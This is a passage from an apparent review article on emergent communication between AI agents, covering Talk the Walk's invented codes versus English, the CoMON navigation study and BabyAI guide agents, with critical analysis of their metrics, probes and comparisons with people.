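In the same blog post, Facebook's researchers say that the discrete agents used "a very limited set of discrete symbols". The only symbols were 0 and 1, but a string of 1,000 of them can hold as much as 125 characters of ordinary typed text, or a sentence of about twenty words. Judged by what the channel allowed, the invented code was therefore no terser than the English that people typed.

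The channel's size only limits what a message could contain, and the agents may have used a small part of it. Some repetition is also useful, because the tourist draws its digits at random and a guide that sees the same fact in many positions can average out the errors. Other experiments have worked with much less spare capacity. Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, trained a speaker and a listener to transmit one of a million combinations of six attributes, which takes at least 20 binary digits. They tried channels of 19 to 25 digits. No pair succeeded with 20 or fewer, but with 22 or more, pairs with large enough networks almost always did. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) calculates the minimum in the same way for language models that invent codes for eight objects, which need 3 digits, and adds that such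 agents don't encode optimally, so the minimum may not be enough.

De Vries and colleagues conclude from the near-tie between the two codes that a discrete channel does not limit localization. The evidence supports this for a channel of 1,000 digits, but it doesn't show what would happen with 50 digits, where the tourist would have to choose what to send.

The Talk the Walk agents also had no reason to be brief, since long messages carried no penalty. In *Over-communicate no more* (2022), a speaker gave hints to a listener in a grid maze, and sending a message competed with taking an action. The agents developed more concise codes and did better at the task than agents given a simple penalty for communicating.

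Brevity may also make codes easier to read. In the navigation experiments of *Learning to cooperate* (2020), some signals resembled human route descriptions, such as "go one step up, one right, one up". The researchers saw this only when the channel was so narrow that the agents had to compress what they knew about the surroundings.

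## Human language on the same task, and whether the comparison was fair

The guide found the tourist's corner about 70% of the time when the agents used invented codes and the tourist had three moves to report. De Vries and colleagues gave the same problem to networks that used English learned from the human players' messages. They then tested every kind of pair on a simplified version of the whole game. The pairs using codes did far better than the networks using English and also scored higher than people. Both results depend heavily on how the comparison was set up.

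### Locating the tourist from what people typed

In the first English experiment, the tourist's messages came directly from the human games. The guide network got one message and the landmark map, and had to pick the corner where the tourist was standing at that moment. A random guess is again right 6.25% of the time.

An English message isn't split into fixed halves for landmarks and moves, as the code is, so the guide has more to work out. The English guide read each message forwards and backwards with an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary. It learned which words to look at for landmarks and which for moves, and it had to estimate how many moves the message described before it could shift its map to match.

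On human messages, the guide was right 16.17% of the time on new maps, and 20.33% when it had the last five messages of the conversation, including the human guide's. Accuracy with a coded message about a single corner was about 33%. The map-shifting mechanism, MASC, added only two to three and a half percentage points on human messages, compared with at least 26 on the codes with three moves, though Facebook described it as effective for English as well as for the codes.

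Many of the messages don't give a location. In the printed game, the tourist types "It is a clothing shop" in answer to a question, and later "crossing the street now". A person who has followed the conversation can use both, but a network that sees only the second can't tell which street it means. The guide did little better on the maps it had trained on (23.46%), so unfamiliar maps were not its main problem. Facebook's researchers were not surprised that the codes did better, because the players' English "wasn't optimized for unambiguous information exchange".

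### Sentences that a network wrote

The second English-using tourist wrote its own messages. One LSTM encoded the landmarks that a human tourist had passed since their previous message, another encoded the moves, and a third generated a sentence word by word. The third network was trained to predict each word of the human's sentence from the words before it.

The trained network assigns a probability to every possible next word, and de Vries and colleagues tried three ways of generating a sentence from these probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most likely word each time. Sampling draws each word at random, according to its probability. Beam search extends several partial sentences at once and returns the most likely complete sentence it finds.

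They also fine-tuned the network using the same policy-gradient method as for the discrete code. The reward came from a guide that had already learned to read human messages and whose weights were fixed. The more probability the guide gave to the right corner, the higher the reward.

| Source of the message | Guide's accuracy on new maps |
| --- | --- |
| Random guess | 6.25% |
| People, one message | 16.17% |
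| People, last five messages | 20.33% |
| Network, sampling | 12.43% |
| Network, beam search with four candidates | 25.02% |
| Network, greedy | 29.05% |
| Reward-tuned network, sampling | 27.05% |
| Reward-tuned network, greedy | 27.30% |

One of the printed examples shows why a network trained to imitate people's messages wrote more useful ones than the people did. The tourist hasn't moved from a corner whose only landmark is a bar. The person there typed "a field of some type", perhaps because they were looking across the street, while the greedy network wrote "at a bar".

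A network that generates a person's chat messages from a list of landmarks can't predict most of what people type. It can mainly predict that people at a bar sometimes mention a bar. When it always chooses the likeliest word, it keeps the landmark and drops the jokes, questions and mistakes. When it samples words instead, it includes them, as in "sec just hard to tell which is a restaurant ?". Sampled sentences were less useful to the guide than real ones.

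Beam search also did worse than greedy decoding, and accuracy fell to 20.87% with eight candidates. De Vries and colleagues don't explain why, but a likely reason is that the most probable whole sentences in a chat are short stock replies, which fit any corner.

After reward tuning, the greedy network wrote this at the bar:

"bar from bar from bar and rigth rigth bulding bulding"

The reward didn't depend on grammar or spelling, and each extra "bar" presumably raised the frozen guide's confidence a little. The sentence also contains "rigth" twice, although the tourist had made no moves. Researchers use the term language drift for this kind of change, in which training for a task makes a network use words less like people do. A person could still pick out the bar from this sentence, but would probably be misled about the moves.

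The tuning slightly lowered the best score, from 29.05% to 27.30%, but more than doubled the score of sampled sentences, from 12.43% to 27.05%. So the reward seems to have taught the network to avoid uninformative sentences, which greedy decoding already did without tuning. The frozen guide also gave poor training feedback, since it had learned from human messages and could locate the tourist from only about one in six of them.

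The best English sentences came close to the 35% upper bound for a message about one corner but never passed it. De Vries and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to name a single landmark but could not yet describe a walk.

### How the agents played the whole game

For the full game, de Vries and colleagues used a simple procedure:

1. The tourist starts at a random corner and makes T random moves. It remembers the corners it saw and the moves between them.
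2. It sends a message about this remembered path. The guide turns the message into a probability for each of the 16 corners and draws one corner at random from these probabilities.
3. If that corner is the target, the system checks the tourist's location. A correct check wins the game, and a third wrong check loses it.
4. If the game isn't over, the tourist forgets the oldest corner, makes one more random move and goes back to step 2, up to a fixed limit on the number of steps.

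As in the human games, the chance level is 3 in 16.

| Pair | Training maps | Validation maps | Test maps | Steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | 18.75% | 18.75% | 18.75% | |
| Continuous code | 89.44% | 86.35% | 88.33% | 34.47 |
| Discrete code | 86.23% | 82.81% | 87.08% | 34.83 |
| English | 39.65% | 39.68% | 50.00% | 39.14 |
| People (all maps together) | 76.74% | 76.74% | 76.74% | 15.05 |

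The code scores are for messages about three moves and the English scores for messages about one corner, because those versions did best. The paper lists the same four numbers for the discrete code with two moves and with three, so one of those rows is probably a copying mistake.

The guide never tells the tourist which corner it has chosen, so the tourist keeps moving at random. The messages can therefore help end the walk at the right moment, but they can't help the tourist reach the target sooner. Moving at random from a random corner, a tourist needs about 32 moves on average to reach a random target, if bumping into the edge of the map counts as a move. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The pairs that used codes took 34 or 35 moves.

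A guide that places the tourist correctly 70% of the time can win 88% of its games because it gets three attempts. If each check had a 70% chance of being correct and mistakes were independent, at least one of three checks would be correct in about 97% of games. The real score is lower, probably because the guide keeps confusing two corners on some maps, and because some games reach the step limit.

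The published pseudo-code compares the target with the first corner in the tourist's remembered path, but the text describes a guide that works out where the tourist is now. This may be a slip in the pseudo-code. If it isn't, a pair can win when the tourist stood on the target three moves earlier and has since walked on.

### Whether the codes beat people

The continuous code scored 88.33%, compared with 76.74% for people. De Vries and colleagues write that their best model exceeds human performance, but the two scores come from different games.

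The human guide had to work out where the tourist was, choose a route to the target, explain it and notice when it went wrong, and the pair exchanged about 17 messages in a typical successful game. The network guides only had to recognise the target once the tourist had wandered onto it. Every message in the network experiments went from the tourist to the guide, so the guide never gave a direction or asked a question, and no two networks held a conversation, in English or in code. People took about 15 steps, less than half as many as the agents, and de Vries and colleagues attribute this to some form of guidance.

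Nobody tested people on the agents' version of the task, so it isn't known whether they would score more or less than 88%. The tourist would wander at random and type a report at every corner, and the guide would only ask for a check. People might do badly simply because the game is dull. The networks sent a complete report after every step, about 34 times in a game, while the human tourists sent about eight messages, some of them small talk.

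The agents also had perfect perception, while people had to recognise the landmarks in photographs. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that this helped, but they give no full-game scores without it. With the team's own landmark classifiers, the agents would probably have scored far lower.

The human score of 76.74% is the success rate over the whole collection, not just the test maps, and the results table repeats it for the training, validation and test maps. The test maps seem to be slightly easier than the validation maps, since a perfect guide could locate the tourist after three moves 92.41% of the time on the test maps and 87.45% on the validation maps. This matters little compared with the other differences, because the continuous code also beat the human score on the validation maps.

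The scores show that a guide and tourist with a trained code and perfect labels recognise the target reliably, but not that the code is a better way for two agents to find their way together. A comparison would need pairs using the code and pairs using human language to play under the same rules, and would need to report how far they walked and how much they talked. In work on the newer DialNav task, *Advancing DialNav through Automatic Embodied Dialog Augmentation* counts both navigation steps and dialogue turns.

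### Whether the codes beat English

The comparison between the codes and English looks better controlled, because all the pairs played by the same procedure and had perfect labels. The codes scored 88.33% and English 50.00%, and the true gap may be even larger. De Vries and colleagues tried eight versions of the English pair, which differed in the number of moves per message and in whether the guide had trained on the paths of human players or on random paths. The 50.00% came from a guide trained on random paths. The equivalent guide trained on human paths scored slightly better on the validation maps (40.93% against 39.68%) but only 40.00% on the test maps. Researchers normally choose between versions by their validation scores, which would have made 40.00% the main result for English.

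The test may also have been small. All eight English scores are multiples of 1/160 on the test maps and 1/320 on the validation maps, which suggests the team played 160 test games and 320 validation games. With 160 games, a pair whose true success rate is 50% will often score four percentage points higher or lower by chance.

The size of the gap depended mostly on how much each message covered. When the tourist could report only one corner, agents using the codes won 52.91% (continuous) and 52.50% (discrete) of games on the test maps, almost the same as with English. On the validation maps, the codes led by seven or eight points. English was thus only somewhat worse than a trained code at naming what was on a corner. The codes had a larger lead only when the tourist could also report its moves and earlier corners and the guide used the moves to shift its map. When the guide did not shift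 its map, agents using the continuous code with three moves won 43.54% of games on the test maps, less than with English and one corner.

English messages worked less well on longer paths. With a guide trained on random paths, success on the test maps was 50.00% for one corner, 25.62% for one move, 19.38% for two and 22.50% for three, which is close to chance. De Vries and colleagues attribute this to the tourist, which could not write sentences about several corners. They think it unlikely that the guide was the cause, because the same mechanism handled long messages well in the invented codes.

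That argument is weak, because an English guide had to pick out the words for each move and guess how many moves there were, which the code guides never had to do. The experiments don't show whether the tourist failed to describe its walk, the guide failed to follow the description, or both. The human messages the tourist learned from are also a poor model, because people who chat while walking usually mention what they can see now and seldom list the last four corners.

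The tourists also trained toward different goals. The code-using tourist and guide trained together, and training shaped their messages entirely to help the guide find the right corner. The English tourist trained to imitate what people typed, whether or not it helped anyone. Only its reward-tuned version trained for the task itself, with rewards from the frozen guide. The comparison is therefore partly between two training goals. A network trained to produce a code by imitating other networks' messages might also have done badly.

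The difference in paths probably mattered less. The agents with invented codes trained on random walks of a fixed length, while the English tourist trained on the paths of human players, which vary in length. But guides trained on human paths and guides trained on random paths got similar validation scores, and de Vries and colleagues conclude that the human paths were varied enough.

The English networks were small even for 2018. They used 128 numbers to represent each word and 256 units to process the sentence, and they were trained on about 10,000 successful dialogues. The guide that Han and colleagues built for DialNav got significantly better at localization with a different network, which suggests that much depends on the network that interprets the language. Language models trained on much of the internet would be an even stronger test, and several later experiments use them.

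These results don't show how good English can be on this task. With perfect labels, a tourist could fill in a template, such as "restaurant, went right, bank, went down, shop", and a short program could read it back. The report would contain everything a perfect guide could use, so in principle English could reach the 92.41% upper bound on localization, well above the 70% that the codes reached. The team didn't test such a template, which would have separated the limits of English from the limits of networks that learn English from chat.

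### What changed between July and December 2018

De Vries and colleagues published the paper in July 2018 and revised it in December. The scores for localization and the full game are the same in both versions, but the claims about people are more cautious in the second.

Under the heading "Humans are bad localizers", the July version reports that the best code let the guide locate the tourist almost 70% of the time, compared with around 20% for the best model using human messages. It also reports that the network's own sentences were more useful for localization than human ones. From these results the team inferred that people "do not always communicate their observations and actions well".

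The inference has a gap because both pieces of evidence come from a network reading messages out of context, and no person tried to locate anyone from them. Human guides got their tourists to the target in three games out of four with the same messages, which would be hard if the messages contained little information about where the tourist was. *Where Are You* tested people directly, and most attempts succeeded. The milder claim that people often leave out useful facts is still probably true, and the mix-up over the banks in the printed game is an example.

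The December version drops both the heading and the inference. It instead describes localization from human messages as "much harder" than from the codes, which is a claim about the task and fits the evidence. It also moves the sample sentences about the bar from the appendix into the main text, where they support a narrower explanation, that people often don't mention the landmark in view, while the network does. The December version adds that the network's sentences do slightly worse than a coded message about one corner.

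The later version changes the other July heading, "Exceeding human performance", to "Comparison with human annotators". The sentence beneath it is almost unchanged and still states that the best model exceeds human performance. Both versions add that people may cope with uncertainty about the tourist's location in other ways, such as giving better guidance or habitually taking particular paths.

The team explained its purpose more clearly than its comparison with people. Both versions describe the full-game scores as baselines, first results for others to improve on, and the December version says they are for future comparisons. Facebook's announcement said that Talk the Walk "isn't a competition between natural language and synthetic interactions". The research was mainly about English. The codes were meant to give the researchers an idea of how well English might do, and the aim was to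 reach that level in words that people can understand.

Part of the same announcement still reads like a report on a competition. It states that people using natural language are worse at localizing themselves than agents using a synthetic code, and that the best code beat human players.

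## A map-holder and a navigator in 3D homes (CoMON)

De Vries and colleagues could show how well their invented codes worked, but they learned little about what the messages meant. Patel, Wani and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents*, built a navigation task mainly to interpret the code. Their agents work inside 3D scans of real homes, one of them sees through a camera, and a message is usually two numbers. No pair uses English and no people take part, so the main comparison is with a single agent that holds the map itself.

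### Coloured cylinders in scanned homes

The task extends *MultiON* (Wani, Patel and colleagues, 2020), a single-agent task that places cylinders 75 cm tall in the scanned homes, each in one of eight colours: red, green, blue, cyan, pink, yellow, black or white. The agent has to visit several of them in a set order, and each leg is 2 to 20 metres long by the shortest path. At each step it moves forward 25 cm, turns 30 degrees left or right, or declares "found". The episode ends in failure if the agent declares "found" away from the current goal or runs out of time after 2,500 steps.

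CoMON (collaborative multi-object navigation) gives two agents different information. The navigator gets colour and depth images from its camera, the colour of its current goal, and its last action. The oracle has no body, but it has a top-down map of the open floor and the goals, and it always knows the navigator's position and heading.

Unlike in Talk the Walk, the navigator rather than the map-holder knows the target, and the map-holder never has to work out where its partner is. Patel and colleagues considered giving the list of goals to the map-holder, like a dispatcher directing a taxi driver, but decided against it because the map-holder would then know nearly everything and the two agents would have little reason to talk both ways.

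The two agents share one reward. They earn 3 points for each goal found and 1 point for every metre the navigator gets closer to its goal. They lose 1 point for every metre it gets further away and 0.01 for every step. The oracle takes no actions, so it can affect the score only through its messages.

### Two rounds of messages before every step

The two agents send their messages at the same moment, then do so again, and only then does the navigator act:

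1. In the first round, the navigator can signal which colour it is after. The oracle also sends a message, but it hasn't received the colour yet.
2. Each agent updates its internal state with what it received.
3. In the second round, the oracle can answer. The navigator sends another message too, but this one has no effect, because it updates a part of the oracle's network that nothing else uses.
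4. The navigator chooses a step.

In the published design, the navigator has a memory that lasts from one step to the next but the oracle does not, so the navigator has to signal its goal again at every step.

### Two free numbers, or weights on two words

The researchers compared two channels. In the unstructured channel, a message is two real numbers of any size. The receiver joins them to its internal state and passes the result through two network layers.

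The structured channel has a vocabulary of two "words", w₁ and w₂, each of which is a list of learned numbers. The sender doesn't pick a word. It sends two weights, p₁ and p₂, which are positive and add up to 1, and the receiver blends its own versions of the words accordingly:

p₁w₁ + p₂w₂

Since p₂ is always 1 − p₁, the message is effectively one number between 0 and 1. This number is continuous, though Patel and colleagues describe the message structure as discrete, and training can backpropagate the navigator's errors through it to the oracle's weights.

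They had first tried sending discrete words, using the Gumbel-softmax method, but could not train the agents successfully. They suspect that the camera images and maps were too complex and that the method is numerically unstable. The failure doesn't seem to be general. The discrete code in Talk the Walk came close to the continuous one, and *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a similar result from a simpler predator-and-prey game, where a classifier could predict an agent's actions from the messages it received almost as well when the messages were strings of bits as when they were continuous.

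### How many goals the pairs found

Wani and colleagues had defined the scores. PROGRESS is the share of goals found, and SUCCESS is the share of episodes in which the agent found all of them. PPL measures path efficiency. It is PROGRESS multiplied by the length of the shortest route and divided by the distance walked. If a pair finds two of three goals and walks 30 metres when the shortest route is 20, its PPL is 2/3 × 20/30, or 44%.

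All the agents trained on episodes with three goals. These are their scores on 1,000 three-goal episodes in homes they had not trained in:

| | Goals found (PROGRESS) | All three found (SUCCESS) | Path efficiency (PPL) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigator alone | 26% | 10% | 16% |
| Random messages, unstructured | 28% | 12% | 18% |
| Random messages, structured | 24% | 9% | 16% |
| Unstructured channel | 63% | 53% | 39% |
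| Structured channel | 70% | 58% | 50% |
| One agent holding the map | 70% | 61% | 52% |

The random messages served as a control. For the unstructured channel, the team drew them with the same mean and spread as real messages, so they did not simply confuse the navigator with unfamiliar input, a problem Lowe and colleagues warn about when researchers cut a channel. The random messages did not improve navigation, so the gain came from the content of the real ones.

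The earlier single-agent results help explain why one or two numbers per message can nearly replace a map. With three goals to find, an agent with a map of only the goals found 70% of them, an agent with a map of only the open floor found 36%, and an agent with no map found 24%. The navigator's depth camera already shows it the walls, so it mostly needs the oracle to tell it the goal's direction and perhaps its distance.

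It is less clear why the structured channel did better. Longer messages of four free numbers gave 68% PROGRESS and 46% PPL, still below the structured channel with two words. Patel and colleagues credit the imposed structure. The reason may instead be that numbers between 0 and 1 are easier to train with than unbounded ones, which ranged from about −60 to 30 in the oracle's messages. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

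The team also tested the same agents on longer lists of goals. In the main text, agents using the structured channel found 63% of the goals when there were four and 52% when there were five, against 41% and 26% for the unstructured channel. The supplement gives the same scores for the unstructured channel but only 50% and 35% for the structured one. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and the supplement's table contains at least one error. PROGRESS and SUCCESS are the same measure when there is a single goal, but the table lists them as 59% and 58% for one of the random baselines. In both sets of figures, the structured channel leads by at least nine points.

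In the supplement, the structured pair beats the single agent with the map, which found 45% of the goals when there were four and 26% when there were five. Patel and colleagues call that agent an upper bound, but it is a trained network that can fall short of what its information allows. Wani and colleagues had already found that an agent with a map of both goals and floor did worse than one with a map of goals alone (62% against 70%), which they attributed to unfinished training. So the tie at 70% shows that the pair did as well as one particular agent with the map, and a better-trained one might do better.

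### Reading the messages

To find out what the messages meant, the researchers recorded them at every step of the validation episodes and looked for links with the goal's colour and position. Most of this analysis used episodes with one goal.

For the unstructured channel, the researchers trained linear probes on the two numbers. A probe on the navigator's first message predicted the goal colour correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing among eight equally common colours. Similar hues also tended to get similar numbers, with red close to pink and both far from yellow and white. This is odd because the navigator receives its goal as a category label, which doesn't encode how similar the colours are. The similarity could have come from the camera images or from chance.

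Another probe used the oracle's second message to predict the angle between the navigator's heading and the goal, in four 45-degree bands that did not distinguish left from right. It was right 58% of the time. Patel and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 25%, which is the right baseline only if the goal falls equally often in each band. A navigator walking towards its goal has it ahead most of the time, so a probe that always answered "ahead" might score well above 25%.

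The oracle's first message seems to supply the missing half of the information by indicating where the goal is. One of its numbers was associated with goals on the left and the other with goals on the right, and a probe picked the correct one of eight bands 51% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. This division of labour can work this neatly only with one goal, because when the map shows three cylinders, the oracle sends its first message before it has information about which one is the navigator's goal.

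For the structured channel, the team sorted the weight p₁ into low (below 0.2), middle, and high (above 0.8) bins and treated each bin as a symbol. They then worked in reverse, predicting the symbol from the facts with a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Given the goal's position relative to the navigator, the forest correctly predicted the oracle's second symbol about 89% of the time. The low symbol corresponded to goals behind the navigator and out of sight, the middle symbol to goals close in front, and the high symbol to goals farther in front.

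The 89% and the 58% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the structured code is clearer. The 89% may also be slightly too high. The data points are single steps, and if the researchers split them at random, the forest was tested on steps right before or after ones it had trained on.

Some of the spatial organisation was built in. Before the oracle's network receives the map, a fixed program crops it to a square around the navigator and rotates it to match the navigator's heading, so "ahead" and "behind" are always in the same places on the map. The agents had to agree on which numbers stand for which region, but they didn't have to discover that directions relative to the navigator are the useful ones.

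### Three symbols for eight colours

The navigator has eight colours to name, but with two words the analysis distinguishes only three symbols. The navigator used two of them. According to the text, it sent low for red, white and black, and middle for the other five colours.

A random forest predicted this symbol from the goal colour with almost 100% accuracy, which sounds like a perfect code for colour. But the prediction runs from colour to symbol. Going the other way, someone who knew the code and received "low" would still have to guess among three colours, and someone who received "middle" among five. They would name the right colour a quarter of the time. (This calculation, and those in the next paragraph, are not in the paper.)

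However, the oracle only has to tell apart the cylinders in the current home, not name their colours. With two cylinders, 15 of the 28 possible colour pairs (54%) fall into different groups, and the symbol then identifies the goal. With three, the current goal is alone in its group only 27% of the time. In episodes with two goals, Patel and colleagues found that the goal's position predicted the oracle's reply 84% of the time when the symbol could separate the goals, and 76% when it couldn't.

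So the oracle must often have been unsure which cylinder the navigator wanted, yet the pair found 70% of the goals. One reason could be that a wrong hint only wastes some steps. The navigator can see colours for itself, so it keeps looking if the oracle sends it to a green cylinder when it wants a blue one.

The message could also carry more information than three symbols would, since the weight is a real number and the middle bin is wide enough to hold a separate value for each of five colours. The evidence is confusing, because the paper's histogram shows nearly all of the navigator's weights close to 0 or 1, which should leave the middle bin almost empty. The label "middle" may be a mistake for "high". The team could have settled whether the weight encodes colour by using a probe to try to recover the colour from the raw weight, as it did for the unstructured channel.

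A three-word vocabulary gave the navigator colour groups of four, two and two, separating 71% of colour pairs. But PROGRESS on three goals stayed at 70% and PPL rose only from 50% to 52%, so imprecise colour naming apparently wasn't what limited the agents' performance.

Agents with too few symbols don't always manage to divide them among the situations they need to describe. In a grid experiment in *Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers* (2025), an observer had 27 possible messages to describe 72 arrangements of a survivor and an obstacle to a rescuer, and the pair never settled on a stable code. A few unlucky collisions with the obstacle could undo an emerging link between a message and a place. The navigator in CoMON learns under easier conditions, because it can use its camera to catch many of the errors that vague messages cause.

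### Whether the navigator acts on the messages

The probes and forests show positive signalling, meaning that messages depend on what the sender observes. For positive listening, meaning that messages change what the receiver does, Patel and colleagues counted the navigator's actions after each symbol from the oracle:

| Oracle's symbol | Where the goal usually was | Found | Forward | Turn left | Turn right |
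| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | behind, out of sight | 0.8% | 43.9% | 24.7% | 30.6% |
| Middle | close in front | 0.3% | 52.2% | 28.7% | 18.8% |
| High | farther in front | 0.0% | 63.4% | 18.9% | 17.7% |

The navigator went forward most often, and never declared "found", when the symbol was associated with a distant goal ahead. This fits the team's reading, but a navigator that ignored every message and walked towards any cylinder it could see would produce much the same pattern, because the symbol and the camera image both depend on where the goal is. The rate of "found" also fits the reading badly. If middle means that the goal is close in front, "found" should be most common after middle, but it was more than twice as common after low.

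Two further tests measured the effect of a deliberate change, the kind of evidence Lowe and colleagues recommend. In the first, the oracle sent random messages whenever the goal was in the navigator's view, and performance did not change. In the second, the researchers put a false goal into the home and left it off the oracle's map, and PROGRESS fell to 29% and PPL to 7%. They conclude that a navigator with a goal in sight ignores the oracle and relies on its camera.

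That habit is reasonable given the training, in which colours never repeated within an episode. A cylinder of the right colour was always the goal, and the navigator was never rewarded for checking with the oracle. A person who heard that the red cylinder was behind them and then saw a red one ahead would probably ask about it, but the navigator has no way to ask, and a single wrong declaration ends the episode.

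The two tests also make the oracle's code look strange. Two of its three symbols describe the area in front of the navigator, where Patel and colleagues suggest precise information is most useful. But when the goal is in sight, the navigator doesn't use the information. Both findings can hold if the finer symbols matter for goals that are ahead but hidden by a wall or too far away to make out. Some of the distinction between "close" and "far" may also have no effect on the navigator, as with the messages in Lowe and colleagues' payoff games.

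The test that would decide this is missing. It would involve replacing a low symbol with a high one when no cylinder is in sight and seeing whether the navigator walks on instead of turning round. The random-message baselines show that messages matter overall, but not that any one symbol has the effect its description suggests.

### What the English paraphrases establish

Patel and colleagues describe the code with English phrases, such as "goal is close in front of you" and "I am looking for the red goal". The researchers wrote these phrases to paraphrase statistical patterns, and the agents never produced or received any English. The patterns support some of the phrases better than others.

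The phrase about the red goal is too specific for the structured code, where the closest accurate paraphrase is "my goal is red, white or black". It fits the unstructured code better, although a probe still got the colour wrong three times in ten. The phrases about position describe fairly well when the oracle sends each symbol, but for the reasons above, they describe less well how the navigator interprets it.

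Translating a symbol as "goal is far ahead" also treats the message as a report, though it could be an order such as "keep walking". In many situations, the same symbol would fit both readings. The researchers looked for signs that the oracle's messages carried the best next action and found no strong signal, which counts in favour of the report reading. They also found no sign that the oracle repeats the goal colour or that the navigator signals whether it can see the goal.

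Even a good probe result doesn't show whether the navigator uses the information the probe finds. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed with artificial data that networks also pick up properties they don't need for their task, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting networks, still lists this as a limit of probes.

Probes also find only what the analyst thought to look for. Newer tools reduce the manual work but keep this limit. In *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026) write that researchers haven't yet studied extensively how to interpret agents' invented messages, and do much of the work by hand. Their algorithm groups messages by a property of the picture they describe, finds the positions where every message in a group has the same symbol, and discards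 positions where that symbol is the same in all groups. It needs discrete symbols, which CoMON's agents don't send, and a person still has to supply the list of properties.

Nobody tried sending the CoMON navigator a message by hand, so only half of what interpretability requires was tested. The missing test would have been easy with the structured channel, where the whole message is one number.

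### The version that failed

In early experiments, Patel and colleagues hid the navigator's position and heading from the oracle, which made the task much more like Talk the Walk. The agents did not reach meaningful performance or develop a usable code, though the paper gives no scores for this version. The researchers suspect that localization was part of the problem, and they removed the need for it to concentrate on interpreting the messages.

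The Talk the Walk agents learned localization under much easier conditions. Their tourist had perfect labels for what it saw and about a thousand digits in which to report it, and the guide received the correct corner after every guess in training. A CoMON oracle would have had to learn the same skill from messages of a couple of numbers based on raw camera images, with only the navigator's reward as feedback.

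People can do it in buildings from the same set of scans, as *Where Are You* showed, but networks that use English often fail. The guide that Han and colleagues trained for DialNav, also in these scanned homes, misplaced the navigator by about 22 metres on average. In homes the agents knew from training, they reached the goal in 27.0% of episodes, or 31.4% when the researchers gave the guide the navigator's true position. In unfamiliar test homes, they succeeded in 11.9% of episodes, or 17.3% with the true position, while a navigator that never spoke to the guide succeeded in 12.7%.

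## Grid-world codes that researchers could read and even send

In *Mastering emergent language*, Mul, Bouchacourt and Bruni (2019) had already run the test missing from the CoMON study, though in a much simpler world. They sent messages to an agent by hand, and it did what they asked about three times in four.

### A guide with nine messages

Mul and colleagues used six of the 19 levels in BabyAI, a game set on a grid of squares. The agent gets an instruction in simple English, such as "put the green box next to the green ball", and sees a 7×7 patch of the grid. At each step it picks one of seven actions, such as turning left, moving forward or picking something up. In the easiest of the six levels, GoToObj, the agent walks to an object in a single room, and in the hardest it has to search a maze of nine rooms.

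They trained the agents in three stages:

1. An expert agent learned the levels by trial and error, and the researchers recorded its games.
2. A guide learned to imitate the expert by predicting its next action at every step.
3. A new agent, the learner, trained on the same recordings while the guide sent it a message at every step.

An ordinary agent in this experiment has one part that processes the instruction and the view and keeps a memory, and another part, the policy, that chooses the action. In the guide, the researchers put a bottleneck between the two that let through only a message of two tokens, each with three possible values (w0, w1 and w2), which makes nine possible messages. The guide learned its code before it had a partner, by compressing the whole situation into one of these messages, from which its own policy had to work out the expert's next action.

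The guide's policy has no memory and receives only the message, so the same message always leads it to the same action, though the paper doesn't spell this out. The published plots are consistent with this. In the level PutNextLocal, for example, the guide took one particular action with probability 1.0 after w0 w0. With nine messages for seven actions, a message can convey little more than which action to take.

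The guide and the learner get the same instruction and the same view, unlike the pairs in Talk the Walk and CoMON. The guide differs only in having more training. Mul and colleagues knew that a learner could master every level alone, so they expected the messages to speed up learning but not raise the final score.

### Faster learning, and reuse at other levels

Averaged over three runs, learners with a guide improved much faster than learners without one on all six levels. The researchers then paired guides trained on one level with new learners on another. On PickupLoc, where the agent has to pick up an object described by its location, guides from two other levels helped almost as much as a guide trained on PickupLoc. On PutNextLocal, where the agent has to put one object next to another, a guide from the same level was clearly best. A single guide trained on three levels at once, with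 no more parameters than the others, was as useful on each level as a guide trained only on that level.

Mul and colleagues conclude that the messages convey skills that apply across levels. This seems right, but it is less surprising if the messages are mostly names of actions, because "turn left" is useful on every level. The guide also kept learning alongside its new partner, so on a new level it could adjust its code as well as reuse it.

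Martinez, Li and colleagues (*In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models*, 2025) trained an informing agent on a range of grid tasks, froze it, and paired it with new learners on tasks the informer had not seen. In a task with a locked door and a key, learners with the informer needed about 1.0 million steps to reach 90% of the best possible score, while a standard learner needed 2.3 million. In a small room with moving obstacles, both needed 1.5 million.

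### How much a message changes the next action

Mul and colleagues used the causal influence of communication (CIC) to test whether the learner was listening to the guide or only responding to the same view. Lowe and colleagues had just proposed CIC as a direct measure of positive listening. According to Peters and colleagues, another team introduced it independently.

The calculation freezes the game at one step, t. The guide's network gives the probability p_t(m) of each message m. The researcher then feeds every possible message to the learner in turn, without changing the view, and notes how likely each action a becomes. Multiplying the two gives the joint probability p_t(a, m), and adding this up over the messages gives p_t(a). The measure is

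CIC = (1/|T|) Σ_t Σ_m Σ_a p_t(a, m) log [ p_t(a, m) / (p_t(a) p_t(m)) ]

where T is the set of steps tested. Suppose the guide is equally likely to send either of two messages, and the learner turns left 90% of the time after one and right 90% of the time after the other. With natural logarithms, the CIC is 0.37. It would be 0.69 if the learner always obeyed and zero if it ignored the messages.

The calculation treats each step separately because a learner may react to the same message differently in different situations. Lowe and colleagues point out that such reactions can cancel out in an older measure, which pooled all the games together. In their own published values for four possible messages, a message that has no effect scores 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4, although the formula gives 0. The same thing happens with six and ten messages, so values from different papers aren't directly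 comparable.

In Mul and colleagues' experiment, the CIC tended to fall during training on five of the six levels. On GoToObj it rose at first and fell only when they included training after the learner had stopped improving. They conclude that learners depend on the guide less as they gain experience.

The CIC could also have fallen because the guide grew more certain which message to send. The guide was still learning in this stage, and the measure gives little weight to messages that the guide is unlikely to send. If the guide is 99% sure which of two messages to send, the CIC can't exceed 0.056 even when the learner obeys perfectly. Mul and colleagues have separate evidence for their explanation, though, since the learner's actions became less closely linked to the messages as training went on.

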